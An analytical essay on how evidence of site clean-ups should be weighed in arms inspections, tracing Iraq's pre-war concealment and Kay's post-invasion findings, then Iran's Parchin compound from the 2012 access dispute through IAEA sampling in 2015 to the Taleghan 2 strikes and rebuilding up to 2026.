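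Some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from more frequent satellite photography. The United States expanded its photography of suspect Iraqi sites in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see more shipments. Al Musayyib had no earlier link with forbidden weapons, so satellites had not photographed it regularly before then. Without earlier images for comparison, analysts could not tell whether the activity there was unusual.

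### What Kay found after the invasion

David Kay, the Iraq Survey Group's first leader, reported to Congress on 2 October 2003, after three months of searching. His *Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report* (2003) described a "systematic sanitization" of papers and computers in a wide range of offices, laboratories and companies suspected of weapons work. People had destroyed hard drives, burned specific files and cleaned equipment of all traces of use.

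Air strikes had wrecked the upper floors of the Revolutionary Command Council's headquarters in Baghdad, but fire had not reached the basement archive. Searchers found small piles of ash among the orderly shelves, where someone had burned single documents or binders. Someone had also destroyed the hard drives. Kay reasoned that a looter would have sold the computers, and that whoever wrecked them wanted to keep their contents from the invading forces. In the laboratories of the Iraqi Intelligence Service, staff had shredded papers and removed the nameplates from office doors. At Abu Ghraib prison in July 2003, one pile of ash was still warm.

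Kay thought much of this destruction had probably happened during the fighting, and some came later. It is therefore weaker evidence of what Iraq did to mislead UNMOVIC than the phrase "systematic sanitization" might suggest.

The same statement reported no stocks of weapons. Kay did not yet rule them out, and said that even the bulkiest materials could fit into a space not much larger than a two-car garage. But as the search went on, it became harder to explain the missing stocks as well hidden. The group interviewed 30 of about 60 leading Iraqi chemical weapons scientists, and all of those interviewed denied any chemical weapons work since 1990. Kay told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. A year later the CIA concluded that Iraq had probably not pursued chemical warfare after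 1991, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported.

But Iraq had hidden some forbidden work. Kay's team recovered a vial of live botulinum bacteria from a scientist's home and learned of undeclared laboratories in the intelligence service. Iraq had also been designing a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres, although the United Nations allowed only 150. In late 2002 Iraq stopped testing the engine and took the test stand apart so that inspectors would not discover the project. Some of the lorries Powell saw at missile sites may have been there for a similar purpose. The missile clean-up did not support the claim that Iraq had chemical stocks.

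### Why Iraq cleaned up without the weapons

In June 1998, American tests on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads found traces of degraded VX, a nerve agent. Analysts took this as proof that Iraq had loaded VX into weapons before 1991, which Iraq denied. After that, Iraqi officials had reason to worry that any contaminated scrap could cause trouble, even if the weapons were gone and all work at the site had stopped years before.

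Iraq also had secrets unrelated to forbidden weapons. According to a passage of the CIA's review reproduced in *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), analysts thought too little about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect, such as its security, its reputation and its technical abilities. Some of the burnt files fit this explanation. In the vaults of the ruling Ba'ath party's intelligence building, Kay's team found that someone had picked out and burned a few binders, which seemed to have held financial and intelligence records.

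Habit probably also played a part. Iraqi officials had spent years preparing sites for inspectors, and few knew that the weapons were gone. According to *Case Study*, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to destroy stocks and stop work. Generals and senior defence officials believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, though they knew nothing about it. An officer who thought another unit might still have such weapons could not safely assume that his own depot had none.

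Fear of attack would have produced many of the same movements. After 11 September 2001, American intelligence saw that Iraq was dispersing military units, apparently because Iraq expected air strikes. The CIA found no evidence that the munitions Iraq moved were chemical. By November 2002 an American invasion was a more obvious danger, and a commander who left missiles in a known depot risked losing them on the first night of an attack.

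Saddam also had reasons not to remove all doubt. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran and Israel to remain unsure whether Iraq still had forbidden weapons. The group also found that his government disliked long-term monitoring because it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions.

Much of this evidence comes from officials in American custody, who had an interest in making the regime's conduct look harmless. The account of the regime's motives relies partly on their testimony, but the finding that there were no stocks does not.

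Suspicion also led to more suspicion. When Iraq admitted more after Kamel's defection in 1995, analysts took this as further proof that it could hide things. LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* quotes the CIA's finding that the added scrutiny then convinced Iraqi leaders that inspections were political and would never end sanctions. If they believed that, they had less to gain from being open.

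### How far a clean-up should change the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a clean-up should count:

Odds of guilt after the clean-up = odds before × (chance of a clean-up if guilty ÷ chance of a clean-up if innocent)

Suppose, for illustration, that guilty states clean up 90% of the time and innocent ones 45%. The fraction is then 2, so a clean-up doubles the odds of guilt. Someone who thought guilt was 50% likely should now think it about 67% likely. Someone who started at 20% should reach only 33%, and someone who started at 90% should reach about 95%. The last person may feel that the images settled the matter, but they were already nearly as confident before seeing them.

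On the same numbers, finding no clean-up should count as evidence of innocence. It would happen in 10% of guilty cases and 55% of innocent ones, so it should divide the odds of guilt by 5.5, which takes someone who started at even odds down to a probability of about 15%. American analysts reasoned differently. The October 2002 estimate, whose main judgements the Carnegie Endowment reprinted, said that the agencies were seeing only part of Iraq's programmes because of its "vigorous denial and deception efforts". The commission found that some analysts read contrary evidence as a sign of further concealment. Checking for a clean-up cannot test a suspicion of guilt if an undisturbed site is taken as a sign of better hiding.

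Clean-ups at many sites may not be much stronger evidence than a clean-up at one. If each of the roughly 30 sites Powell cited independently doubled the odds that Iraq was hiding something, together they would multiply those odds by about a billion. But a single order to prepare for air strikes could have sent lorries to all of them. In that case the 30 clean-ups reflect one decision and should raise the odds by little more than one clean-up would.

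More frequent photography can also make each sighting weaker evidence, because satellites catch more ordinary traffic that looks like a clean-up. If it raised the illustrative figures to 95% for guilty states and 80% for innocent ones, a sighting would raise the odds of guilt by only about a fifth.

A clean-up is stronger evidence when an innocent state would have had little reason to do it. Powell's signs at Taji would have been strong evidence if such guards and trucks were found only at chemical bunkers. The charge also has to be specific. Taking apart the missile test stand was good evidence that Iraq was breaking the range limit, but it had almost no bearing on whether Iraq had anthrax.

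### When the clean-up is itself the offence

A government can answer that it does not need to infer what a cleaned site held. According to the United Nations summary of Powell's speech, Resolution 1441 treated false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, as a further material breach. In *Powell's U.N. Speech*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Phillips (2003) argued that Powell had to prove only that Iraq was not cooperating, not that it possessed weapons. Phillips thought Powell had proved this "beyond a shadow of a doubt".

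The principle is sound, because if a state could destroy evidence without penalty whenever inspectors could not say what it contained, destroying it would always be the safer choice. On this view, Iraq breached the ceasefire terms in 1991 even though it destroyed real weapons, because the terms required destruction under international supervision.

The accuser still has to show that somebody removed evidence. The Taji images did not show this, since a truck may leave a declared depot without breaking any rule. A breach of the duty to cooperate might justify more intrusive inspections or continued sanctions, but it does not show how dangerous a state is. Powell went on to argue that Iraq's weapons were a grave threat to the world, which could be true only if the weapons existed.

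Iraq did breach some of its disarmament obligations. The commission confirmed that it had deployed missiles with ranges beyond the permitted limit, and Kay's team found items that it should have declared. These breaches were far smaller than the hundreds of tons of chemical agent in the October 2002 estimate, but they mean that SIPRI went too far when it later wrote that none of the three premises for the invasion was true. The premises were that Iraq had forbidden weapons, was developing more and was failing to meet its disarmament obligations.

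## What did Iran do at Parchin while access was being negotiated?

Parchin is a military explosives factory south-east of Tehran. It covers about 40 square kilometres and has hundreds of buildings, but the dispute that began in 2012 concerned one small compound in the north. The IAEA suspected that a building there held a steel chamber in which Iran had tested parts of a nuclear weapon. While the two sides argued over the terms of a visit, Iran rebuilt much of the compound.

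### The alleged chamber

In an implosion bomb, ordinary explosives surround a core of uranium or plutonium and squeeze it until a chain reaction can start. The squeeze has to be even, so the explosives must detonate almost simultaneously over their whole surface. To check this, designers blow up a mock-up whose core is natural uranium, tungsten or another substitute, so there is no nuclear explosion. These tests are called hydrodynamic experiments because metal under such pressure flows like a liquid. In a November report, the IAEA (2011) called them "strong indicators of possible weapon development".

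Member states had told the agency that Iran built a large vessel for these experiments and installed it at Parchin in 2000. They said Iran put up a building around the vessel and later raised an earth bank between that building and the one next to it. The agency thought the bank meant Iran had probably used high explosives inside. Commercial satellite images were consistent with this account but could not show what was inside the building.

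The agency also used a publication by a foreign expert who was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help the country make tiny diamonds with explosives. From this and other evidence, it concluded that the vessel could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosives. News reports identified the expert as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist. He firmly denied helping to build the vessel, according to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011).

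A book Danilenko published in 2003 describes a very similar chamber. *Modifications at the Parchin Site* (Albright, Kelleher-Vergantini and Coughlin, 2015) gives its dimensions as 19 metres long and 4.6 metres across, with a volume of 315 cubic metres. The middle section had 700 tonnes of reinforced concrete around it. David Albright runs the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that published much of the satellite imagery of Parchin. Open Briefing gives almost the same size, 18.8 by 4.6 metres, and attributes it to Western intelligence agencies. The match is weak confirmation, because whoever described the Parchin chamber could have taken the measurements from the book.

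Some evidence of the chamber was more direct. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, said the agency had obtained a photograph of it. The Associated Press published a drawing of the chamber based on the account of someone who had reportedly seen it at Parchin.

SIPRI objected mainly to the timetable. Danilenko supposedly designed the chamber in 1999 and 2000, yet Iran supposedly installed it in early 2000, which left no time to make a vessel about as large and thick as an early reactor's pressure vessel. SIPRI (2015) later blamed the agency for accepting these dates without basic technical analysis. The objection casts more doubt on the date than on the chamber's existence, since Iran could have installed it a year or two later. But the agency said it had confirmed the date independently, so if the date were wrong, its other findings would be less convincing.

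SIPRI also thought such a chamber was of little use for a first bomb. Other countries had tested outdoors for decades, and Pakistan had used tunnels. The chamber was too large for the smallest experiments and too small for a full-scale one. The earth bank was one of the smallest at Parchin and could just as well have been there to stop a beam from an industrial X-ray machine. Albright and Avagyan (2013), in *Taking Stock and Moving Forward*, replied that the American, Soviet and British programmes had all used chambers for this kind of work. Iran would also have had a reason to pay for one, since a chamber hides tests from satellites and keeps the dust from spreading.

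Albright and Avagyan describe three tests that Iran might have carried out there, and each would have left different evidence:

- A test of the system that sets off the explosives could have used up to 50 kilograms of them and no uranium.
- A scaled-down test of the squeeze would have used about 50 kilograms of explosives around a hemisphere of uranium metal.
- A test of the neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, would have needed only a few grams of uranium.

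Swipe samples could not reveal a test that used no uranium, so inspectors would have needed the chamber, the measuring equipment or the records to prove that one had taken place.

IAEA inspectors had visited other parts of Parchin twice in 2005, after a member state alleged that Iran was testing explosives there. They used satellite images to choose places of interest. This compound was not among them, and the inspectors found nothing relevant. On the first visit, Iran made them choose one of several sections of the complex to visit. The agency identified the compound only in March 2011, from new information.

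Iran maintained that these visits had settled the matter. Its state news agency, IRNA, wrote in *IAEA counter-claim issued versus IAEA claim on Iran* that Heinonen had declared all doubts about Parchin resolved after two rounds of inspection. But Heinonen, who had led the visits, told the Christian Science Monitor in May 2012 that the IAEA needed access to the site soon (*Satellite images suggest Iran cleaning up past nuclear weapons-related work*, 2012).

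### The talks of 2012

The IAEA told Iran in January 2012 which location it meant. If the chamber was real, Iran could have identified the location from the November 2011 report, which described the cylinder, the building around it and the earth bank. Access time would then have started about two months earlier, though Iran made no visible use of those months.

IAEA negotiators asked to visit Parchin during talks on 29 to 31 January, and again on 20 and 21 February. Iran refused both times. After the second round, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, called the refusal "disappointing" (IAEA, 2012).

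In Vienna on 14 and 15 May, Iranian negotiators said that a visit to Parchin would not be possible until both sides had agreed on the "structured approach", a plan for settling every question about possible military work. Amano flew to Tehran on 21 May, where Saeed Jalili, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told him that the remaining differences were no obstacle to a deal. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Amano had been about to sign, and that difficult talks between Iran and the world powers in Baghdad two days later appeared to have delayed the agreement.

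Iranian officials then said that Parchin was a military site and that the IAEA had not produced convincing reasons or documents to justify a visit, according to Dawn's *Iran not ready for visit to suspect nuclear site* (2012). Further talks on 8 June and 24 August also failed. By November the agency had proposed 13 topics for the plan and sent Iran its first questions about Parchin, which Iran had not answered. Iran still had not admitted inspectors to the compound in February 2015.

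Iran had some legal basis for refusing access. It had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, and the IAEA was asking for a voluntary visit, on which Iran could set conditions. But the Security Council had reaffirmed in 2010 that Iran must give the IAEA access "without delay" to all the sites it requested.

Albright and Avagyan thought the IAEA should probably have demanded a special inspection in early 2012, because it would then have decided how to carry out the inspection. By January 2013 they expected Iran to defy such a demand. Heinonen instead suggested that a quieter, less specific request might have worked better. It would also have told Iran less about where to clean.

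No freeze applied at any point in the talks. The IAEA and its governing board repeatedly asked Iran to stop work at the compound, but Iran continued. In the notation used earlier, *F* was zero and *A* was long enough for almost any kind of removal.

### The works from 2012 to 2015

The IAEA had satellite images from February 2005 to January 2012 that showed virtually no activity at or near the building. It listed the changes since then in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (30 August 2012) and in another report that November. Albright's institute published images between the two reports.

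Albright's institute saw the earliest signs of a possible clean-up in an image of 9 April 2012, in which streams of water appeared to run from the chamber building. Water appeared again on 7 June, near an object beside the building. By 21 June the object was at another building just to the south, where there were fresh traces of water. Albright and Avagyan (2012), in *Activity at Parchin Explosive Testing Site Continues*, thought the object might be a water tank that workers were moving around to clean the buildings. Washing could remove loose uranium dust from floors, walls and equipment, but it is less likely to remove dust trapped under paint or in cracks, and the runoff could carry uranium into the soil outside.

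Workers demolished small buildings between 9 April and 25 May. On 30 May, Herman Nackaerts, the IAEA's deputy head, showed diplomats satellite images in which two or possibly three small buildings that had stood in April appeared to be in ruins. The agency later counted five demolished buildings or structures and said Iran had also removed power lines, fences and all the paved roads. Tearing down an outbuilding could destroy any contaminated surfaces inside it, as well as signs of how the compound worked, such as where staff had controlled a test. Albright's institute could not establish why Iran had demolished the buildings.

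Iran also removed equipment and external pipes from the chamber building. Even without a trace of uranium, the pipes might have helped inspectors identify a chamber like the one in Danilenko's book, which had a system for spraying water inside it and pumping out the air.

By 21 June workers had cleared away the debris of one demolished building, and the roads inside the perimeter had disappeared. Workers had also moved earth around the northernmost building, another building of interest to the IAEA. By November, according to the IAEA (2012), Iran had scraped more than 25 hectares, dug deeper at the compound and brought in new earth. This work could remove any uranium that earlier tests or the washing had carried outdoors.

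The agency's warnings grew stronger as the work went on. In May it wrote that the activity could hamper verification, and in November that inspectors' ability to verify anything would have been "seriously undermined" by the time they gained access.

Rebuilding was under way by the autumn. The chamber building had a covering over it in August. By 7 November both main buildings had new or repainted roofs, and workers were building a new wall on the western side. *Update on Ongoing Construction at the Parchin High Explosive Test Site* (Albright and Avagyan, 2012) reported white or grey roofing and an almost complete security perimeter on 9 December. By 17 January 2013 workers had rebuilt the smaller of two demolished buildings and dug what looked like the foundation of a new one.

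The changes to the main buildings probably threatened more evidence than the earthworks did, because indoor swipes were the inspectors' best hope of finding uranium. Iran altered or replaced the walls and roof of the chamber building, and did the same at the northernmost building. Inspectors could no longer swipe the old surfaces that workers had replaced.

By August 2013 Iran had laid asphalt over large sections of the compound. Asphalt does not remove evidence from the soil, but inspectors would have to break through it to reach the soil, and on a voluntary visit they would need Iran's permission to do that. Images from the rest of 2013 showed no significant changes.

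Work started again in early 2014. There were building materials and debris at the site in January. In April there were more in front of the two main buildings, two lorries or containers had moved, and there was dirt or water runoff by the northern building. By August similar runoff and debris had appeared in front of three southern buildings, and much of it was still there in October. The debris suggests work inside the buildings, which could have been ordinary repairs or removed more of the old surfaces.

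Most of this material had gone by 31 January 2015. Gravel or recycled asphalt lay in front of the northern building, and Albright and colleagues took it as a sign that Iran might be preparing to resurface the ground again. The first talks at which the IAEA asked to visit Parchin had ended exactly three years earlier, on 31 January 2012.

Albright and Avagyan pointed out in July 2012 that Iran could also have removed the chamber itself, if it existed. The IAEA's August and November reports mention no sign of this, but the images that Albright's institute published were often weeks apart, with more than six weeks between those of 9 April and 25 May. A crew could have cut up the steel under a roof and driven the pieces out without appearing in any image.

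### A clean-up or a building site?

Albright's institute interpreted the work at Parchin as an attempt to destroy evidence. In its account, workers would grind down the surfaces inside the building, collect the dust, wash the rooms and then refit them with new materials and paint. They would also remove the soil, because the washing had contaminated it. The institute pointed to Iran's record too, especially its razing in 2003 and 2004 of Lavizan-Shian, a Tehran site linked to military nuclear work. Lewis (2012), an American arms control scholar, jokingly made the same comparison.

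Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, disagreed in *Kelley on Parchin* (Kelley 2012), a short article that Lewis published that June. He examined the three areas where Albright's institute had marked moved earth. Almost all of this ground lay outside the compound's fence. The southern area looked to him like the foundation of a new structure, though he admitted that the purpose of the work there was uncertain. In the central area he could still see old trees and scrapings, so he doubted that anyone had moved earth there. Lorries had been dumping earth in the northern area since at least March 2000. The ground beside the test building, where any uranium would have fallen, was untouched.

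SIPRI, with which Kelley was associated, extended the argument after Iran had begun rebuilding. It accepted that Iran had bulldozed about 25 hectares, but said that part of this was a field 500 metres north of the building, where workers had levelled old piles of dirt. On the building's west side, they had removed only some parking pads. The covering others had called a shroud was pink insulation, which workers fitted before putting on a new roof. SIPRI expected traces of uranium to remain after any such work.

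Iran offered little explanation. Its representative to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, dismissed the allegations as baseless noise, and Iranian officials called the talk of a clean-up a joke. In a letter of 29 August 2012, Iran told the agency that the reported activities near the compound had "nothing to do with specified location by the Agency". That cannot be true of the new roofs and walls on the building the IAEA had named, though it might be true of activity in a field half a kilometre away.

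Later images supported Kelley and SIPRI on some points. They showed new roofs on the buildings that had been covered, a new perimeter in place of the old fence, and one of the demolished buildings rebuilt. A state that wanted only to remove evidence could have stopped after the demolition. The earthworks also fit construction better, because they covered 25 hectares, equal to a square 500 metres on each side. That is much more ground than anyone would need to scrape to clean up around a few buildings.

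The image of 21 June contradicted, within the month, Kelley's claim that the ground inside the fence was untouched. It showed earth movement around the northernmost building and no remaining roads within the perimeter. Albright and Avagyan also reported that most of the surrounding vegetation was gone. Their January 2013 account mentions no building in the south, where Kelley expected a foundation, although the new perimeter did extend further south than the old one.

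The number of demolished buildings remained in dispute. SIPRI could find only one, probably a garage, and wrote that a second small structure was still standing in the latest images. Albright's institute said Iran had at least partly demolished the second structure and then rebuilt it. In 2015 the institute still listed only one building as completely demolished and one as partly demolished. The IAEA's figure of five is hard to reconcile with either account, unless the agency was counting much smaller structures.

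Even if uranium traces would survive, as SIPRI claimed, Iran might still have tried to remove them, either because officials misjudged the method or because they hoped to improve their odds. Albright and Avagyan thought SIPRI was too confident, since rebuilding had defeated the IAEA's sampling at another Iranian site. IRNA made the same argument as SIPRI in 2013, citing Stephan Vogt of the IAEA's sample laboratory as believing that nobody could wipe away radioactive traces completely. If Iran believed this and had done nothing nuclear at Parchin, it had little to fear from an early visit.

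The timing is the best evidence that the work was connected with the IAEA's request. Unlike the analysts who misread Al Musayyib in Iraq, the agency had earlier images for comparison, and these showed little activity over seven years. If Iran had planned to renovate the compound for its own reasons at some point between February 2005 and April 2012, with every month equally likely, the chance of the work starting in the last three months would be about 3%, so coincidence is possible but not very plausible.

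But even if the request for access prompted the work, Iran was not necessarily removing uranium. A military expecting foreign inspectors may remove conventional equipment or change a layout it considers secret. Some critics suggested that Iran was altering the site to win more concessions in negotiations over a visit. This explains the early work better than the later work, because each round of building left less for inspectors to find and so made access less valuable.

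Roofing work does not easily explain the long stream of water, and SIPRI acknowledged that the refurbishment might have included attempts to clean the inside of the building. The repairs and the clean-up could have been the same job. Replacing walls and a roof for ordinary reasons removes the same dust as doing it to destroy evidence, and the two look alike from above. Only samples from inside the building could help settle the question, and the IAEA did not obtain any until 2015.

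## What did inspectors find at Parchin, and what has happened to the site since?

Iran gave the IAEA access to the Parchin compound after reaching a nuclear deal with six world powers in July 2015. On 14 July Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed a "road-map" for settling the agency's old questions by the end of the year. A separate, confidential arrangement covered Parchin. On 20 September Amano and Tero Varjoranta, his head of safeguards, entered the building that had allegedly held the chamber. It was the agency's first visit to the compound, almost 44 months after it first asked for access.

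Amano told reporters that he had seen signs of recent renovation in the building but no equipment. The IAEA later said that the floor had an "unusual cross-section" and that the ventilation system looked incomplete. It did not explain the floor's significance. A chamber weighing hundreds of tonnes would have needed a special foundation, but so would other heavy machinery.

The two officials could establish little by looking around a room. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said their visit lasted only a few minutes and they carried no equipment, not even a mobile phone, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran: UN nuclear watchdog did not oversee Parchin sampling*. Any new physical evidence had to come from swipe samples, which Iranian technicians had taken in the days before.

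### Who took the samples

IAEA staff usually take environmental samples themselves. In August 2015 the Associated Press reported on a draft of the Parchin arrangement, under which Iranian experts would instead collect the samples in front of video and still cameras and then hand them over (CBS News carried the AP report in *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique*).

Accounts differed on whether IAEA staff were present for the sampling. *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015) reported that Western diplomats expected the agency's experts to be there to observe. Najafi said Iran had not let any inspector in, either to take samples or to supervise. Amano said the work had gone ahead "under our responsibility and monitoring", which does not require anyone from the agency to have been in the room. *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, a paper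 from Albright's think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, gives the most likely account, that inspectors directed the sampling but were not physically present.

Varjoranta defended the procedure, saying that the IAEA had agreed where the technicians would swipe for samples, tracked the process by GPS, filmed it, checked that they followed each step and had colleagues review the plan. He said the agency had let inspected countries take their own samples more than 40 times. Heinonen, the former head of safeguards, called Iran a particularly sensitive case and said he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had been allowed to take its own samples.

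The 40 precedents do not refute Heinonen's objection, because the risk depends on whether the person taking the samples would prefer to find nothing. Cameras and GPS make it hard to swap samples or take them in the wrong building, but they are a poorer substitute for an inspector who notices a crack in the floor and decides to swipe it. After three years of building work, such cracks were among the most likely places for uranium dust to have survived.

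### The assessment of December 2015

The IAEA reported its results on 2 December 2015 in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (GOV/2015/68), which mentions the uranium only in a footnote. The laboratories had found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The IAEA considered this too few to indicate "a connection with the use of nuclear material".

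Natural uranium, which has not been enriched, was the right kind for the alleged tests, and the chemical processing distinguishes the particles from the uranium in ordinary soil. But people can carry particles this small on their clothes and shoes, and Iran had worked with natural uranium elsewhere. Between 1995 and 2000, for example, it ran experiments to make uranium metal at a research laboratory that the IAEA later checked. The two particles could have reached Parchin from such a place.

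The IAEA gave no figure for how often similar particles turn up in Iranian buildings with no nuclear past, so it is hard to judge how much suspicion these should raise. The result also did not settle the earlier dispute about the building work. SIPRI had expected uranium to survive any refurbishment, so finding only two particles would suggest that nobody had blown up much uranium there. If the work could defeat sampling, as Albright's institute thought, the two particles might be all that remained. Tests without uranium would have left no uranium particles to find.

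Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained no explosive compounds or ingredients that would have pointed to long storage, and the IAEA concluded that its information "does not support" Iran's account. The IAEA was right not to go further and call the account false, because renovation can remove traces of stored chemicals as well as traces of uranium. If the account was true, the renovation may have destroyed the best evidence for it. The result also makes it less likely that Iran tampered freely with the samples, since it could then have supplied some that matched its account.

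Old satellite images supported the agency's case more than the samples did. At a meeting on 14 October, Iran produced an aerial photograph to dispute the IAEA's images. The agency then obtained more images from several sources, one of them commercial, which supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had been at the location in the summer of 2000. Iran's activities at the site after 2012 could not alter those images. The images did not prove that the cylinder was an explosive chamber, and the agency could establish only that it was no longer in the building on 20 September 2015.

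The IAEA judged that Iran's work at Parchin since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there, as it had warned in November 2012. The agency also had information that Iran halted its weapons programme in late 2003 and that staff then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little trace of what they had done. If that included Parchin, the first clean-up came about eight years before the agency first asked for access, so no deadline for entry could have prevented it.

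The agency still concluded that Iran's programme as a whole had included a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. It found that none of this had gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It could reach these conclusions because it had other evidence, on detonators, computer models and the organisation of the work, to which Parchin added little.

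### What the Israeli archive added

In 2018 Israel seized an archive of documents on Iran's past nuclear work. *Taleghan 2* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) uses these documents to describe two buildings at Parchin that had explosive chambers, named Taleghan 1 and Taleghan 2 in the archive. Amano had entered Taleghan 1, which held the larger chamber. According to the archive, Iran used the building for hydrodynamic experiments and for work on a neutron initiator.

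Taleghan 2 stands less than 200 metres away and appears to be the northern building whose walls and roof Iran also replaced. The archive's photographs show a smaller chamber there and a flash X-ray machine, which takes pictures fast enough to show the inside of an explosion. Beside them is a sphere about eight centimetres across. Albright and colleagues identify it as a scaled-down version of the system that would set off a bomb's main explosives at many points at once. They say Iran reportedly tested it in the building in 2003.

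If the documents are genuine, SIPRI was wrong to doubt that a chamber existed. SIPRI also thought the earth bank could have been there to stop an X-ray beam, and it may have been partly right, since the archive places an X-ray machine next door. The IAEA had been asking about only one of two chambers, and nothing in its 2015 assessment suggests that Amano and Varjoranta went into the second building.

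Everyone who uses this evidence depends on Israel, which has since bombed the site twice. Israel could choose which documents to show, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a photograph of a steel chamber was taken at Parchin. Iran told the IAEA in 2015 that the Amad Plan, the weapons programme that the archive describes, had never existed. The photographs agree with what member states had told the IAEA before 2011, but the agency did not name those states, and the agreement is weaker evidence if Israel was one of them. The agency later found undeclared nuclear material or activities at other Iranian sites, which makes the archive's general picture more believable but does not confirm what it shows of the rooms at Parchin. The building there was empty in 2015, so it could not confirm this either.

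### The first strike on Taleghan 2

On 25 October 2024 Israel bombed four buildings at Parchin. Three were used to mix rocket propellant. The fourth was Taleghan 2, which Albright's institute identified from the archive (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

The news site Axios reported that Iran had recently been doing weapons research there and kept equipment for making plastic explosives. An unnamed Western government told Albright and colleagues that it had evidence of recent nuclear weapons work in the building. Albright's group thought the equipment was probably for making very pure PETN, an explosive Iran had used in its multi-point system under the Amad Plan. PETN also has many civilian and conventional military uses.

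Satellite images support this claim much less than the confident reports suggest. The compound looked abandoned for several years after 2015. Later, a white vehicle was sometimes parked beside the building, and in October 2021 some unidentified equipment or materials appeared along its south side. Iran was evidently using the building for something, but a vehicle and some equipment or materials could be found outside almost any workshop.

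Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, said that November, when asked about the strike, that the agency had no information that nuclear material had ever been at Taleghan 2. Albright and colleagues pointed out that nobody had claimed it had been, since the reports concerned work on explosives.

Within ten days Iran had put a makeshift structure over the ruins, sorted the debris into piles and set up screens to block the view from the ground. By 24 November the screens were gone, but the structure remained. Albright and colleagues interpreted this as an effort to remove the remains of sensitive equipment unobserved. That may be right, but a military that has just been bombed has reason to hide what it salvages, whatever the building was for. The bombing wrecked the building, which inspectors are not known to have entered, and destroyed much of what they might have found there.

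### Rebuilding, burial and a second strike

Rebuilding began in mid-May 2025. According to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso in *New Construction Identified at Taleghan 2*, a satellite image of 20 May showed a black temporary cover over the ruins, and by 12 June workers were laying foundations in front of it. The next day Israel began a 12-day war on Iran, which the United States later joined. Their targets included nuclear sites but not Taleghan 2, where construction continued. By the end of August workers were putting up a large hall with an arched roof.

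In *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High-Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso describe a metal cylinder about 36 metres long and 12 metres across, visible inside the building in satellite images from September to November that year, before workers closed the roof. They thought it might be a new explosive chamber, but noted that such vessels are also used in conventional weapons work and that they could not tell from the images what the object was. The cylinder would have about 13 times the volume of the chamber in Danilenko's book, so their similar shape is weak evidence that the two had the same purpose.

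Iran then buried the hall. Workers were pouring concrete over it in December. By mid-January 2026, Iran had covered most of it, put a high wall around the site and added anti-aircraft guns nearby, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) in *Imagery Update*. Workers had begun adding soil by 5 February, and it covered a large part of the building by 13 February, the Institute for Science and International Security reported in *Taleghan 2 facility is now being buried* (2026). William Goodhind, an imagery analyst, noticed that the roof's colour closely matched the surrounding soil and thought this was probably deliberate (Middle East Online's *Satellite images reveal Iran’s rapid fortification of military sites*).

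Iran and the United States were negotiating at the time, and Albright wrote in a post quoted by The Jerusalem Post that "stalling the negotiations has its benefits". The benefit this time, unlike in 2012, was protection from bombs. Concrete and soil need not destroy any evidence inside a building, but they block the view from above, so any later judgement about the cylinder has to rest on a few images from one autumn.

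War broke out again on 28 February 2026, and an image from 11 March showed three large holes in the roof. Analysts suspected American bunker-busting bombs because of the holes' size and precision, until Israel said it had carried out the strike, according to The War Zone's *Did B-2s Just Drop GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators* (2026). The Israeli military claimed that Iran had used the compound to "advance critical capabilities for developing nuclear weapons" (Arab News' *Israel claims it struck Iranian nuclear arms site* (2026)), but the holes are not evidence for that claim.

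Repairs started in early June. Crews cleared debris, covered the holes with dirt and later sealed them with concrete. That same month, Iran and the United States agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would not advance its nuclear programme for 60 days while they negotiated a final agreement. Crissy (2026) wrote in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* that the repairs could breach the memorandum. They would do so only if Taleghan 2 belonged to the nuclear programme, which is disputed. A standstill that names no buildings and provides for no inspections is hard to enforce at a site like this. Unless the two governments extended it, the 60-day period had expired by the end of August.

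The most recent published image of the site dates from 13 September 2026. Iran had stretched a tarpaulin over the buried hall, and lorries, bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers were at work around it, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*. A new concrete apron along one side would give more protection from blast. Albright's institute wrote that it was still unclear why Iran kept rebuilding the site. Iran may be attached to it as a weapons site, or may want it because a building set into that hillside suits any work with explosives, judging by the institute's description of the ground.

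### What can be learned without entering

Satellite images of Taleghan 2 have been good evidence of construction. They show the hall's outside dimensions, the order in which Iran built and covered it, and the date of each stage to within days or weeks. They also showed the cylinder, which Iran had tried to hide under a temporary cover until late August 2025. Outsiders relying only on an official statement would not have known it existed.

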